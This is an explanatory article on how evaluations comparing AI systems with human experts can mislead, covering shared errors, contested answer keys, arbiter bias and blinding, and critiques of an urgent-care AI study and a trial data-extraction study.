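*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on 2,133 written medical cases that qualified doctors had already diagnosed online. Individual doctors left the right diagnosis off their lists of diagnoses in 49% of cases overall, but in 62% to 70% of the cases where a given model had also left it off. The models, which included GPT-4, are now old.

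| | Both wrong | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| **Shi and colleagues: lay raters and Claude Sonnet** | 22% | 13% |
| **Xu and colleagues: lay raters and GPT-5-mini** | about 22% | about 16% |
| **Zöller and colleagues: doctors and five models** | 24% to 34% | 17% to 26% |

With thousands of possible diagnoses, many of these shared failures show up as disputes rather than agreed cases, because the doctor and the model choose different wrong diagnoses. In Zöller and colleagues' data, when a doctor and a model both put a wrong diagnosis first, they were less likely to have chosen the same one than two models that were both wrong.

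Two smaller studies suggest that the cases an accurate AI still gets wrong may be ones that experts miss too. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), five AI systems diagnosed 150 cases, and all five failed on eight of them. On seven of those eight, every doctor who saw the case also failed. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40 cases, and it misdiagnosed four. Most of the senior doctors were wrong on 17 of the 40 cases, including all four that Claude misdiagnosed. If Claude's errors were independent of the doctors' errors, all four would fall among those 17 cases about 3% of the time.

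### A million mammograms

The most useful measurement comes from breast cancer screening, because later diagnoses can reveal cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, ran a commercial AI on just over a million Norwegian mammograms from 2004 to 2021. Two radiologists had read each one at the time. The radiologists found 5,977 cancers, and doctors later diagnosed another 1,812, called interval cancers, usually within two years of a negative screen.

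If the AI flags the 10% of examinations it scores as most suspicious, it catches 92.8% of the cancers that screening found but only 38.2% of the interval cancers. Of the 7,789 cancers, the AI and the experts both missed 1,120, compared with about 361 if their errors had been independent.

Those 1,120 cancers are only about 0.1% of all the examinations, so leaving them out would barely affect overall accuracy, but it would substantially inflate sensitivity. If an investigator had checked only the examinations that the radiologists or the AI flagged, they would have found only 6,669 cancers, even with a perfect arbiter. The AI's sensitivity would have appeared to be 93.5% instead of 80.1%, and the radiologists' 89.6% instead of 76.7%.

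Some of the 1,120 misses may not be errors, since the cancers may not have been visible yet. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 interval cancers and judged that 41% showed no sign of cancer, even in hindsight. If the same was true of the Norwegian interval cancers, and the AI missed all the invisible ones, removing them would leave about 380 shared misses. That is still three times the roughly 120 expected if the AI's and radiologists' misses were independent.

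The figure of 1,120 may also be too low, because an AI can flag the right examination for the wrong reason. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers 18 interval cancers in women with previous breast surgery or biopsy clips. The AI gave 10 of these examinations an intermediate or high risk score, but it marked the cancer in only three. Some of the interval cancers credited to the AI in the Norwegian analysis could be lucky flags of this kind.

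### When the experts disagree

The comparisons so far have assumed that each case has a known right answer. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much the results can change without one. In a crossover study, 51 high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI's help and once without. The X-rays came from a public collection, and the AI had learned from that collection's labels.

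The students' scores against those original labels rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the AI, a statistically significant gain (*p* = 0.002). A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the X-rays without seeing the original labels and judged 23 of the 50 too borderline to label. On the other 27, the students' scores rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that was not statistically significant in the main analysis (*p* = 0.178).

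Baltay and colleagues looked for evidence that the AI had learned the collection's mistakes and that students got credit for copying them, but found none. The AI agreed with the original label on 61% of the 28 X-rays where the new panel disagreed with that label, compared with 82% of the rest. Their explanation is that the reference labels are contested. Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 borderline X-rays, where seeing the AI's answer raised the students' scores by 7.7 points, compared with 2.5 points on the other 27. On the borderline X-rays, the AI's answers moved students towards one collection's conventions, and nobody can say whether those conventions are correct.

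The new panel isn't clearly better than the old labels, as Baltay and colleagues acknowledge. Its three members agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict on the five-point arthritis scale. The benefit may also be real but small, since two secondary analyses of the 27 clear X-rays found a significant gain. Even so, an investigator who used this panel to audit cases where the AI and experts agreed would record some differences in experts' thresholds as shared errors.

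Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, work out how such disagreement affects comparisons between AI and experts. They model an expert's answer as the flip of a biased coin. If the answer key is a majority vote, and experts side with the majority on a given case with probability *p*, then a new expert's expected score is also *p*. On cases that split five experts 3 to 2, a new expert should score about 60%, hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing on a yes/no question. A weak AI can therefore appear as good as an expert if enough test cases are contentious.

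They tested this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. Three other radiologists and several AI models took the test. One task was to say whether the image showed a medical device, such as a tube or pacemaker.

| Original five radiologists | X-rays | New radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Split 3 to 2** | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| **Unanimous** | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |

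The radiologists lead by 5 to 7 points on the contentious X-rays and by 26 points on the clear ones. Other evidence is weaker. For enlarged hearts, Gemini scores far below the radiologists on the unanimous X-rays on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, but only six of those 162 X-rays showed an enlarged heart. For a large set of mammograms, Elangovan and colleagues had no extra doctors, so they simulated one by drawing from the labels in the answer key, which automatically gives the simulated doctor a score of 100% on unanimous cases.

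Contentious cases are a particular problem for discrepant analysis because the AI and the expert are likely to disagree on them. At the first hospital, the AI was right on 100 disputed X-rays and the radiologist on 50. Suppose "right" means the view that most specialists would take, specialists split 3 to 2 on every one of those X-rays, and a single specialist acts as arbiter. The AI would then win, on average, about 80 disputes and lose 70, which shrinks its lead from five points to one.

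Elangovan and colleagues recommend collecting several expert opinions on each case and reporting results separately for cases with high and low agreement. That would make the comparison clearer, but it can't reveal errors that all the experts share. If every radiologist misses the same tumour, the case goes into the high-agreement group with the wrong answer, and an AI that finds the tumour is marked wrong.

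### Settling the question in one field

The overlap between AI and expert mistakes varies too much across tasks to apply a figure from mammography to, say, legal questions. Measuring it in a given field requires blind checks of randomly chosen cases on which the AI and the expert agreed, using a method independent of both.

When the AI and the expert agree, the hardest part of checking their answer is making the check independent. Another radiologist may have had the same training as the first, and another language model may well share the AI's mistakes. It is better to follow patients until the disease becomes apparent, as in Norway, or to do a biopsy where one is justified. The person doing the check shouldn't know what the AI and the expert said, or even that they agreed. Including some disputed cases helps conceal the agreement.

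Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals run a similar audit before they adopt a language model. Doctors would record their diagnoses before seeing the model's, and the hospital would score both against a standard it had chosen in advance. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, doctors are wrong on 9.5%, the model on 7.5%, and both on 1.5%, about twice the 0.7% expected if their errors were independent.

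The margin of error on that 1.5% runs from 0.9% to 2.5%. This is precise enough to correct an accuracy figure, which would be too high by only a point or two. Showing that errors are close to independent takes far more data. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital reject a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent, and check more cases if the margin of error includes that limit. At the example's error rates, a model whose errors were independent would pass an audit of 1,000 cases only 3% of the time, and an audit of 20,000 cases 60% of the time. Amoei and colleagues know of no published count of errors shared by unaided doctors and a fixed language model on a hospital's own patients.

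## Whether the arbiter favours one side

An arbiter's mistakes can change who is ahead, unlike errors that the AI and the expert share. If the arbiter favours the AI, a study can report that the AI beat an expert who was in fact more accurate, even if the two never made the same mistake.

### Even-handed mistakes shrink the lead

Suppose the arbiter decides each dispute correctly with probability *a*, whichever side is right. As before, *d* is the share of cases in dispute and *w* is the share of disputes in which the AI is right. The AI then wins a share *a* of the disputes where it is right and 1 − *a* of those where it is wrong, so its apparent win share is

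*w*′ = *aw* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)

The true gap in accuracy is *d*(2*w* − 1), and replacing *w* with *w*′ gives

apparent gap = (2*a* − 1) × true gap

At the first hospital, the AI was right on 100 disputed images and the radiologist on 50, a lead of five points for the AI. A panel that gets 80% of disputes right would credit the AI with 80 of the 100 images it got right and 10 of the 50 the radiologist got right. The count becomes 90 to 60, and the lead shrinks to three points.

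An even-handed arbiter therefore understates the lead. It reverses the ranking only by chance or if it is wrong more often than right. The lead can shrink a lot, because disputed cases tend to be hard. In Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, the human tiebreakers were right on about 62% of disputes. Their mistakes favoured the AI, but if the mistakes had been even-handed, the AI's eight-point lead would have looked like two points.

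### Lopsided mistakes can reverse it

To allow for this, let *h* be the probability that the arbiter picks the AI when the AI is right, and *k* the probability that it picks the AI when the AI is wrong. Then

*w*′ = *hw* + *k*(1 − *w*)

Suppose an AI and an expert disagree on 300 of 1,000 cases, and the AI is right on 120 (40%) of them. The arbiter picks the AI in 90% of the disputes the AI gets right and in 40% of those the AI gets wrong.

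| | Disputes | Arbiter picks AI | Arbiter picks expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 120 | 108 | 12 |
| **Expert right** | 180 | 72 | 108 |
| **Total** | 300 | 180 | 120 |

The expert is really ahead by 60 cases, or six points. The study reports that the AI is ahead by six points.

This arbiter decides 216 of the 300 disputes correctly, or 72%. An even-handed arbiter with the same accuracy would have reported a lead of 2.6 points for the expert, which is smaller than the true lead but ranks the two correctly. Readers therefore can't judge a ranking from the arbiter's overall accuracy alone and need to know both *h* and *k*.

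If *k* is below one half and *h* above it, the AI will appear to be ahead whenever its true win share exceeds (½ − *k*)/(*h* − *k*), which is 20% in this example. Any AI that is right in between 20% and 50% of the disputes would therefore outrank a more accurate expert. Berger and colleagues' tiebreakers were worse. They picked the AI's answer in 71% of the disputes where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. At those rates, even an AI that was wrong in every dispute would have appeared to be ahead. The tiebreakers hadn't seen the AI's answers, so they can't have been deferring to it. More likely, they tended to make the same mistakes as the AI.

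A reader who knows neither *h* nor *k* can still work out how much bias would overturn a result. Each dispute that the arbiter wrongly gives to the AI shifts the margin by two in the AI's favour. An AI win by 100 to 50 would really be a tie if the arbiter had wrongly given the AI 25 more disputes than it wrongly gave the expert, which is one-sixth of the 150 disputes.

### When the arbiter knows which answer is the AI's

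Some arbiters know where each answer came from, as the adjudicators did in the urgent-care comparison. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested how this knowledge affects experts in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* They asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an AI had.

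When the mark of 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought it came from an AI. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics increased the difference to 0.30 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too generous, the colleague or AI label made no clear difference.

The teachers rated the AI grader's ability below the human grader's, although the difference was smaller when the mark was harsh. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence, but the evidence is indirect because teachers were asked about these perceptions only after they had seen the mark. If medical arbiters behave similarly, they might forgive an AI's false alarms but not its misses, or the reverse. That would distort sensitivity and specificity differently, even if the overall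 count of disputes looked fair.

Labels can also help the human side. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge logical fallacies, participants gave an average overall rating of 3.90 to material with a human label, 3.14 to material with an AI label and 3.02 in a control condition. The AI-label and control ratings did not differ significantly, so the human label seems to have raised ratings more than the AI label lowered them. These averages cover only participants who correctly recalled their label. An investigator can't assume that unblinded arbiters lean towards the AI, or that biases towards each side cancel out.

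### Seeing the AI's answer first

An arbiter may also move towards the AI's answer just because it is already on the screen. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much this can inflate a model's score. They hired crowdworkers to label 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, using a list of 20 themes. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted as correct if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided and others saw a model's suggestions.

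The researchers scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that the model finds.

| | Against unaided people | Against people who saw that model's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| **Llama 3.1** | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Each model's labels were identical in both columns, so the whole increase came from changes in the people's choices. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels when working unaided, and 81% to 87% in the groups that saw the suggestions, including one group told that they came from an AI. All five people backed 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided, and 38% when the interface had highlighted the labels in advance. Five arbiters who have all seen the same suggestion may therefore agree because they saw it, whether or not it is right.

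The themes were subjective, and unaided workers often disagreed with one another, so 0.47 isn't necessarily closer to the truth than 0.79. Specialists might also resist suggestions better than crowdworkers do, though *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

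### Being asked to confirm an objection

How an investigator frames the question can also bias the result. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in 565 doctor's notes that three commercial AI scribes had drafted from consultations. One AI model proposed possible errors, and a panel of that model and a second one tried to refute them. Two clinicians then checked separate samples that included both confirmed and rejected errors, without knowing which ones the panel had confirmed.

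One clinician judged 29 of 30 items to be genuine errors, and the other judged 16 of 16. Between them they accepted all 13 items that the panel had rejected. Fox and colleagues point out that this could mean either that nearly all the flags were real or that the clinicians tend to accept whatever they are asked to check. The panel had rejected some of the 13 as unimportant rather than false, so the clinicians may well have been right. Including some items known to be false would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

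The same risk arises when an investigator shows the arbiter only the AI's objections to an expert's answers and asks whether each is valid. An arbiter who accepts every objection gives the AI a win share of 100%, regardless of how often the AI is right.

Fox and colleagues also measured the effect of the instructions by having an AI model review the same 1,295 possible errors under two sets of them. The model confirmed 9.3% of the errors when told to refute any that it defensibly could, and 79.0% when told to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. Similarly, a hospital favours the radiologist if it tells its panel to overrule the radiologist only when the radiologist is clearly wrong, and favours the AI if it asks the panel whether the AI's reading is reasonable.

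### Fluent but wrong

Even with names removed, the arbiter can still see each side's style. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They then tested whether AI models could do the rating. Among 908 criticisms that each had ratings from two scientists, both scientists judged 36 incorrect and 743 correct. GPT-5.4 accepted 13 of the 36 and rejected 41 of the 743.

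AI reviewers wrote 10 of the 13 criticisms that GPT-5.4 wrongly accepted, but only 37% of the 908 criticisms overall. One of the 10 declared a paper's method mathematically impossible, citing a real statistical problem that the paper had already dealt with. Kim, Yoon and colleagues conclude that precise technical wording made weak claims persuasive. They also report that informal phrasing seemed to count against human reviewers, who wrote 29 of the 41 criticisms that GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected.

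The second finding is weak. Human reviewers wrote 63% of all the criticisms and 71% of the wrongly rejected ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The first finding is stronger, but it rests on only 13 cases, and AI reviewers may have written a disproportionate share of all the incorrect criticisms.

### Arbiters related to a contestant

An AI arbiter might also favour its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI models answered medical questions and ranked one another's answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. Every model favoured itself, including some whose answers were among the weakest. A model may prefer answers from its own family because they are better, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses, which is why the comparison with other judges matters.

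Not every test finds favouritism. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested whether judges preferred answers from their own model family, after allowing for how people and unrelated judges scored the same answers. The largest effect was 0.035 standard deviations, well within what chance would produce. In the scribe study, an OpenAI tiebreaker settled 812 disputes between another OpenAI model and an Anthropic model, and sided with the Anthropic model in 531. This is weaker evidence of neutrality than it looks, because the Anthropic model was stricter and the tiebreaker, also under strict instructions, rejected most of what it reviewed.

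An arbiter from another company may still favour one side, because AI models share errors across companies. In the vaccine study, Llama's labels scored 0.44 against unaided people but 0.62 against GPT-4's labels. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed with one another on the significance of 85% to 89% of criticisms. The models agreed with individual scientists on only 54% to 65%, and the scientists agreed with each other on 60%. An AI arbiter that tends to make the same mistakes as the AI under test will side with that AI too often when it is wrong, which raises *k*.

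Human panels can have the opposite bias. Radiologists with the same training as the first radiologist may make the same mistakes and side with their colleague when only the AI is right, which lowers *h*. At the first hospital, an *h* of 70% would put the radiologist ahead even if *k* were zero.

The choice of panel members matters even when they all have the same training. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists decided which of an AI's flags were meaningful. The three applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement, so the AI's measured accuracy depended on whose judgment was the reference.

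An arbiter's likely bias can help a reader weigh a result. An AI's win over a radiologist is more convincing if a panel of radiologists judged it than if an AI arbiter gave the same score.

### Blinding

The simplest safeguard is to have the arbiter answer each question without seeing either contestant's answer. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) did this with records of AI agents handling customers' requests. People labelled each record without seeing any automated evaluator's output. When the labels needed adjudication, the researchers kept the original labels and wrote down the reason for each final decision, so readers can see what the adjudication changed.

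Some questions have long answers that an arbiter can only compare side by side. Investigators can remove the names, shuffle the order and put both answers into the same format, but an AI arbiter may still recognise where each answer came from. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time with no other information. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts generated by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

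Having a person rewrite the AI's answer may not help either. When people wrote stories in their own words from a model's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 still recognised the ideas as an AI's in 98% of cases, although Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%. Desai and colleagues show that models can identify a source, but not that this affects their judgements. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that explicit knowledge of who wrote an answer didn't explain the favouritism. A bare yes or no gives an arbiter much less to recognise or be swayed by, so investigators should reduce answers to that where they can.

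Blinding also can't correct a biased choice of disputes. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) had people and AI models choose between two labels for how exposed a work task is to AI, shown in random order and without saying which system had produced which. But the researchers had picked tasks that were easy to relate to and on which their own label had a visible advantage. They acknowledge that the results favour their labels by construction and can't be generalised to all disagreements. The arbiter needs to see every dispute or a random sample.

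### More arbiters and a way to abstain

Several arbiters are better than one if their mistakes are independent and favour neither side. If each of three arbiters is right on 72% of disputes, their majority is right on 81%, and the apparent gap rises from 44% of the true gap to 62%.

Adding arbiters may do nothing about a leaning they share. Suppose three independent arbiters each pick the AI in 90% of the disputes where it is right and 40% of those where it is wrong, as in the reversal example. Their majority picks the AI in 97% of the disputes where it is right and 35% of those where it is wrong. The AI's apparent win share is still 60%, and even with 11 such arbiters it would be 55%, although the AI is right in only 40% of the disputes. A panel whose members come from different backgrounds is more useful than a large panel of similar people.

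Arbiters should also be able to say "neither" when both contestants are wrong or the evidence is unclear, because an arbiter who must pick a winner may fall back on the side they favour. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared two AI judges, JEV and GPT-6, and let human adjudicators mark a dispute as indecisive, which counted for neither side. On one benchmark, the adjudicators sided with GPT-6 in 57 of 69 disputes and with JEV in one, and marked the other 11 as indecisive. Reporting the indecisive disputes lets readers check that GPT-6 would have won even if all 11 had gone to JEV.

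### Measuring the bias

Investigators can estimate *h* and *k* by mixing in disputed cases with known answers, such as X-rays of patients whose diagnosis later became certain. The arbiter shouldn't know which cases these are. Rearranging the formula for the apparent win share then gives the true one:

*w* = (*w*′ − *k*)/(*h* − *k*)

In the reversal example this is (0.6 − 0.4)/(0.9 − 0.4), or 40%, which puts the expert ahead again. Kim, Yoon and colleagues used a correction of this type, published by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen in 1978, to adjust the results of an AI model that judged whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. They estimated the model's error rates from 164 human-labelled pairs.

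The correction needs a lot of data. If the investigator plants 100 cases where the AI is right and 100 where it is wrong, the margin of error on the 40% is about 16 points either way, so the study can't show which side is ahead. Even with unlimited planted cases, the margin would be nearly ten points, because chance affects the arbiter's verdicts on the 300 real disputes. The margin widens as *h* and *k* get closer. For tiebreakers like Berger and colleagues', with *h* at 71% and *k* at 53%, the formula multiplies any error in the apparent win share by more than five.

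The planted cases also need to be as hard as the real disputes. Cases whose diagnosis is certain may be clearer than most, so an arbiter who does well on them may do worse on the real disputes.

In November 2026, Abou Mrad and colleagues proposed a "matched baseline" for AI models that grade clinical text. Several clinicians apply the same criteria as the AI to the same cases, without seeing its scores or one another's. The investigators decide in advance how to settle disagreements. The clinicians' scores show how much they differ among themselves, which helps to separate disagreements specific to the AI from ordinary variation. Auditors who don't know the AI's verdict also check a random sample of the agreed cases. Abou Mrad and colleagues say that their requirements still need to be tested for feasibility and benefit.

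A hospital could use the same idea to test its arbiter by having a second radiologist read the 1,000 images and sending that radiologist's disagreements with the first to the panel, mixed in with the AI's. If the panel backed the second radiologist in two-thirds of disputes, as it did the AI, then either the first radiologist is unusually weak or the panel favours whoever challenges the original reading. Either way, the AI's win share would not be evidence that it reads X-rays better than radiologists in general. The test could add considerable work, since two radiologists who are each right 80% of the time would disagree on 320 of the images if their errors were independent.

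## Medical and research studies that ranked AI above experts

In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) found that an AI system gave optimal advice in 77.1% of visits to a virtual urgent-care clinic, while the clinic's doctors made optimal decisions in 67.1%. News outlets across the United States covered the study, and some presented it as AI beating doctors. Other researchers have reported that AI beats people at copying data from trial reports, and one team called its system's performance "superhuman". How well the evidence supports each claim depends on which answers the researchers checked and who checked them.

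### Urgent-care advice

The clinic, Cedars-Sinai Connect, is a joint venture between a Los Angeles hospital and K Health, the company that makes the AI. A patient first answers about 25 questions in a chat. The AI combines the answers with the patient's medical record and suggests a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A doctor then sees the patient by video and decides what to do. Zeltzer and colleagues compared the AI's initial suggestions with the doctors' final decisions in 461 visits from June and July 2024.

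A visit counted as agreed only if the AI and the doctor matched on the type of diagnosis, the drug and its dose, the tests and any referrals. This rule gave 262 agreed visits and 199 disputed ones. Four arbiters, all doctors with at least ten years' experience, scored every disputed visit and a random 85 of the agreed ones. To avoid verification bias, each sampled agreement counted as 3.08 visits (262 divided by 85).

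Two arbiters scored each visit, and a third joined them if their scores were more than one level apart. The weighted results were as follows.

| Score | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimal** | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| **Reasonable** | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| **Inadequate** | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| **Potentially harmful** | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The AI had the better score in 20.8% of visits and the doctor in 11.3%. In the other 67.9% they tied.

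These percentages are more believable than figures based only on the disputes, because the arbiters also checked some of the agreements. Neither the AI nor the doctors were optimal in about 14% of visits, roughly twice the 7.5% expected if their scores were independent. If the arbiters gave the AI and the doctors the same score whenever the two agreed, at most 44 of the 262 agreed visits were less than optimal. Counting every agreed visit as optimal would then have raised the AI's figure to at most 87% and the doctors' to at most 77%, leaving the gap at ten points.

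### Most of the lead came from urinary symptoms

For urinary symptoms, the arbiters preferred the AI in 40.8% of visits and the doctor in 9.2%. These symptoms accounted for only a fifth of visits but about 28 of the AI's overall net lead of about 44 visits. For respiratory symptoms, which made up nearly two-thirds of visits, the figures were 15.9% and 11.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. For vaginal symptoms, the arbiters preferred the AI and the doctor equally often, in 14.4% of visits each.

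The urinary result probably reflects how the study defined good care. The study counted a decision as optimal only if it followed clinical guidelines, and one example of inadequate care was failing to order a urinalysis and urine culture for a patient with recurrent urinary infections. K Health had built guideline-based rules into the AI, so the AI was well suited to this standard.

The arbiters' reasons fit this explanation. In 111 disputed visits, the AI and the doctor got different scores and at least one gave inadequate or potentially harmful advice. The arbiters preferred the AI in 71 of these and the doctor in 40. Their most common reason, in 22.8% of the 111, was that the doctor had left out a useful test or treated the patient without enough evidence. Another 16.3% involved other departures from guidelines. When the arbiters preferred the doctor, the most common reason was that the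 AI had sent someone to an emergency department unnecessarily.

Zeltzer and colleagues acknowledge that they had no follow-up data, so they can't show that patients would have done better on the AI's advice, although following guidelines is usually good medical practice.

### Arbiters who knew which advice was the AI's

The arbiters knew which advice came from the AI because it had a fixed structure, while the doctors wrote some of theirs as free text. Zeltzer and colleagues accept that this may have biased the scores. K Health funded the study, and its employees helped extract and analyse the data and conduct the adjudication. Eight of the eleven authors worked for the company.

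As safeguards, the paper reports that Zeltzer, an economist at Tel Aviv University, supervised the statistics and that the three authors from outside K Health led the interpretation with full independence. However, two of those three worked at Cedars-Sinai, which has its own stake in the clinic. The paper also names Zeltzer and a Cedars-Sinai author as responsible for the study's design, but its list of contributions credits six K Health employees with conception and design.

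The sponsor's involvement matters more because the scores were so subjective. The first two arbiters were more than one level apart on at least one side's advice in 114 of the 199 disputed visits, but in only 2 of the 85 agreed visits. For instance, one might have called a decision optimal and the other inadequate. The final scores had an average kappa of 0.756, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The arbiters recorded these scores after discussing the visits on which they had differed most, so the kappa doesn't measure how well they agreed independently.

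In *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, a doctor's critique of the study, Shahriar asks whether those discussions helped the AI or the doctors. Zeltzer and colleagues did not report this, or how often the arbiters reached a consensus.

The arbiters preferred the AI in about 96 visits and the doctor in about 52. If they wrongly preferred the AI in 22 more visits than they wrongly preferred the doctor, the AI and the doctors did equally well. A bias of that size, one in nine of the disputed visits, is possible when arbiters disagree this much. Arbiters who know the source of an answer don't always favor the AI, but that bias is hard to rule out here, given who ran the study. Retyping both sets of advice into the same form would have been an easy way to guard against it.

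### What each side could see

Doctors could read the AI's suggestions during the visit, but they had to scroll down to find them, and nobody knows how many did. Zeltzer and colleagues think this makes their findings a conservative estimate of how much AI could improve care. They may be right, because if some doctors improved their decisions by reading good suggestions, they would have scored lower without the AI. But doctors could also have followed bad suggestions, in which case the study understates how well they do alone.

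The two sides also had different information. The AI had only the chat and the medical record, and the arbiters could mark it down for missing something that the patient first mentioned on the video call. The doctors had the whole call, but the arbiters read only a transcript, so they might have marked a doctor down for a sound decision based on how the patient looked. The first problem put the AI at a disadvantage and the second the doctors, and the published data don't show which effect was larger.

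Finally, the comparison covers only visits where the AI was confident. When the chance that a patient needed to go to an emergency department was neither high nor low, the system suggested considering a referral and withheld its other advice. Zeltzer and colleagues excluded 133 visits for this reason, about a fifth of those with complete records. Shahriar points out that they had already limited the study to simple complaints.

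The AI's lead in optimal decisions amounts to about 46 visits. To cancel it, doctors would have had to be ahead by about 34 percentage points on the 133 excluded visits, a very large gap. The exclusion is also less unfair in practice than it sounds, since every patient sees a doctor whether or not the AI gives advice. But because of the exclusion, the study can't support a general claim that AI outperforms urgent-care doctors. A more defensible conclusion is that, for common complaints on which this system was confident, its advice followed guidelines more often than the doctors' decisions did.

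### Copying data from trial reports

A systematic review gathers the studies on a question and summarises their results. Reviewers copy figures such as patients' ages, doses and outcomes from each study into tables, a slow job known as data extraction. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could take over part of this job in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*.

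Two teams worked side by side within six real reviews. On the human-only team, one person extracted the data and another checked them. The AI-assisted team worked the same way, except that Claude extracted the data. The study therefore compared two ways of working and did not test the AI alone. The Claude versions used, from 2.1 to 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

The reviews yielded 9,341 data elements from 63 studies. The table combines the published results with error types and times from the talk *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2025).

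| | AI-assisted | Human-only |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| **Major errors** | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| **Missed data** | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| **Fabricated data** | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| **Median time per study** | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

The arbiters didn't know which team had produced which data. *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2024), an earlier version of the talk, describes their procedure. The first arbiter decided whether the two extractions matched, consulted the original articles, rated the severity of any error and named the team at fault. The second reviewed all the mismatches, and a third settled any differences between the first two. According to the 2025 talk, arbiters checked the journal articles when they found a discrepancy. Neither talk mentions checking a sample of the agreed elements, so the researchers probably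 counted them as correct.

The published figures fit that reading. The teams disagreed on 22.8% of elements, and their error rates of 9.0% and 11.0% total 20.0%, so every reported error could have come from a disputed element. The arbiters could also decide that neither team was wrong, which may explain the remaining disputes. For example, a vague definition might lead one team to record results for everyone assigned to a treatment and the other only for those who completed it.

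The two teams may well have made some of the same errors, since missed data were the most common error on both. If both overlooked a number in an awkward table, both would record it as missing, and the error would go uncounted because their answers matched. Gartlehner's 2025 talk cites earlier studies in which extraction by one person and checking by another left errors in 16% to 24% of cases. The human-only team used the same method and had an error rate of 11%. It may have been better or had easier material, but uncounted shared errors would also produce a low figure.

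If the human-only team's true error rate was 16%, the two teams would have made the same error on 5% of all elements, or about one in 15 of those on which they agreed. Accuracy would fall to 86% for the AI-assisted team and 84% for the human-only team, leaving the two-point gap unchanged.

That gap is also less certain than it looks. The confidence intervals are about as narrow as they would be if all 9,341 elements were independent, but 3,265 of them came from just seven studies, and one confusing article can cause several errors. The teams differed by only 0.2 points in major errors, which are those that could lead a review to the wrong conclusion.

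Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge that judging matches and classifying errors was subjective, and that tracking time consistently was difficult. They conclude only that AI assistance may be a viable and more efficient alternative to human-only extraction. The evidence supports that well. The arbiters were blinded, a US government health agency and the research institute RTI International funded the work, and the AI-assisted team saved a median of 41 minutes per study without an apparent loss of accuracy.

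### Accuracy on the disputes alone

*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a plan for a similar study with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two teams will extract data from 100 Canadian trials in children's medicine. One senior researcher will be the blinded arbiter, and the person who checks Claude's work will remove any wording that reveals its source.

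The protocol states that the arbiter will not check the agreed elements. It also defines accuracy as the share of *disputed* elements that a team got right. This definition avoids assuming that every agreement is correct, but it produces a very different number from the accuracy that Gartlehner and colleagues reported.

If all the counted errors were in disputed elements, the AI-assisted team was right on about 61% of the disputes and the human-only team on about 52%. Across all elements, the same teams' accuracy was 91% and 89%. A reader who saw only the figures for disputes might think that both teams were poor and that AI had made a large difference.

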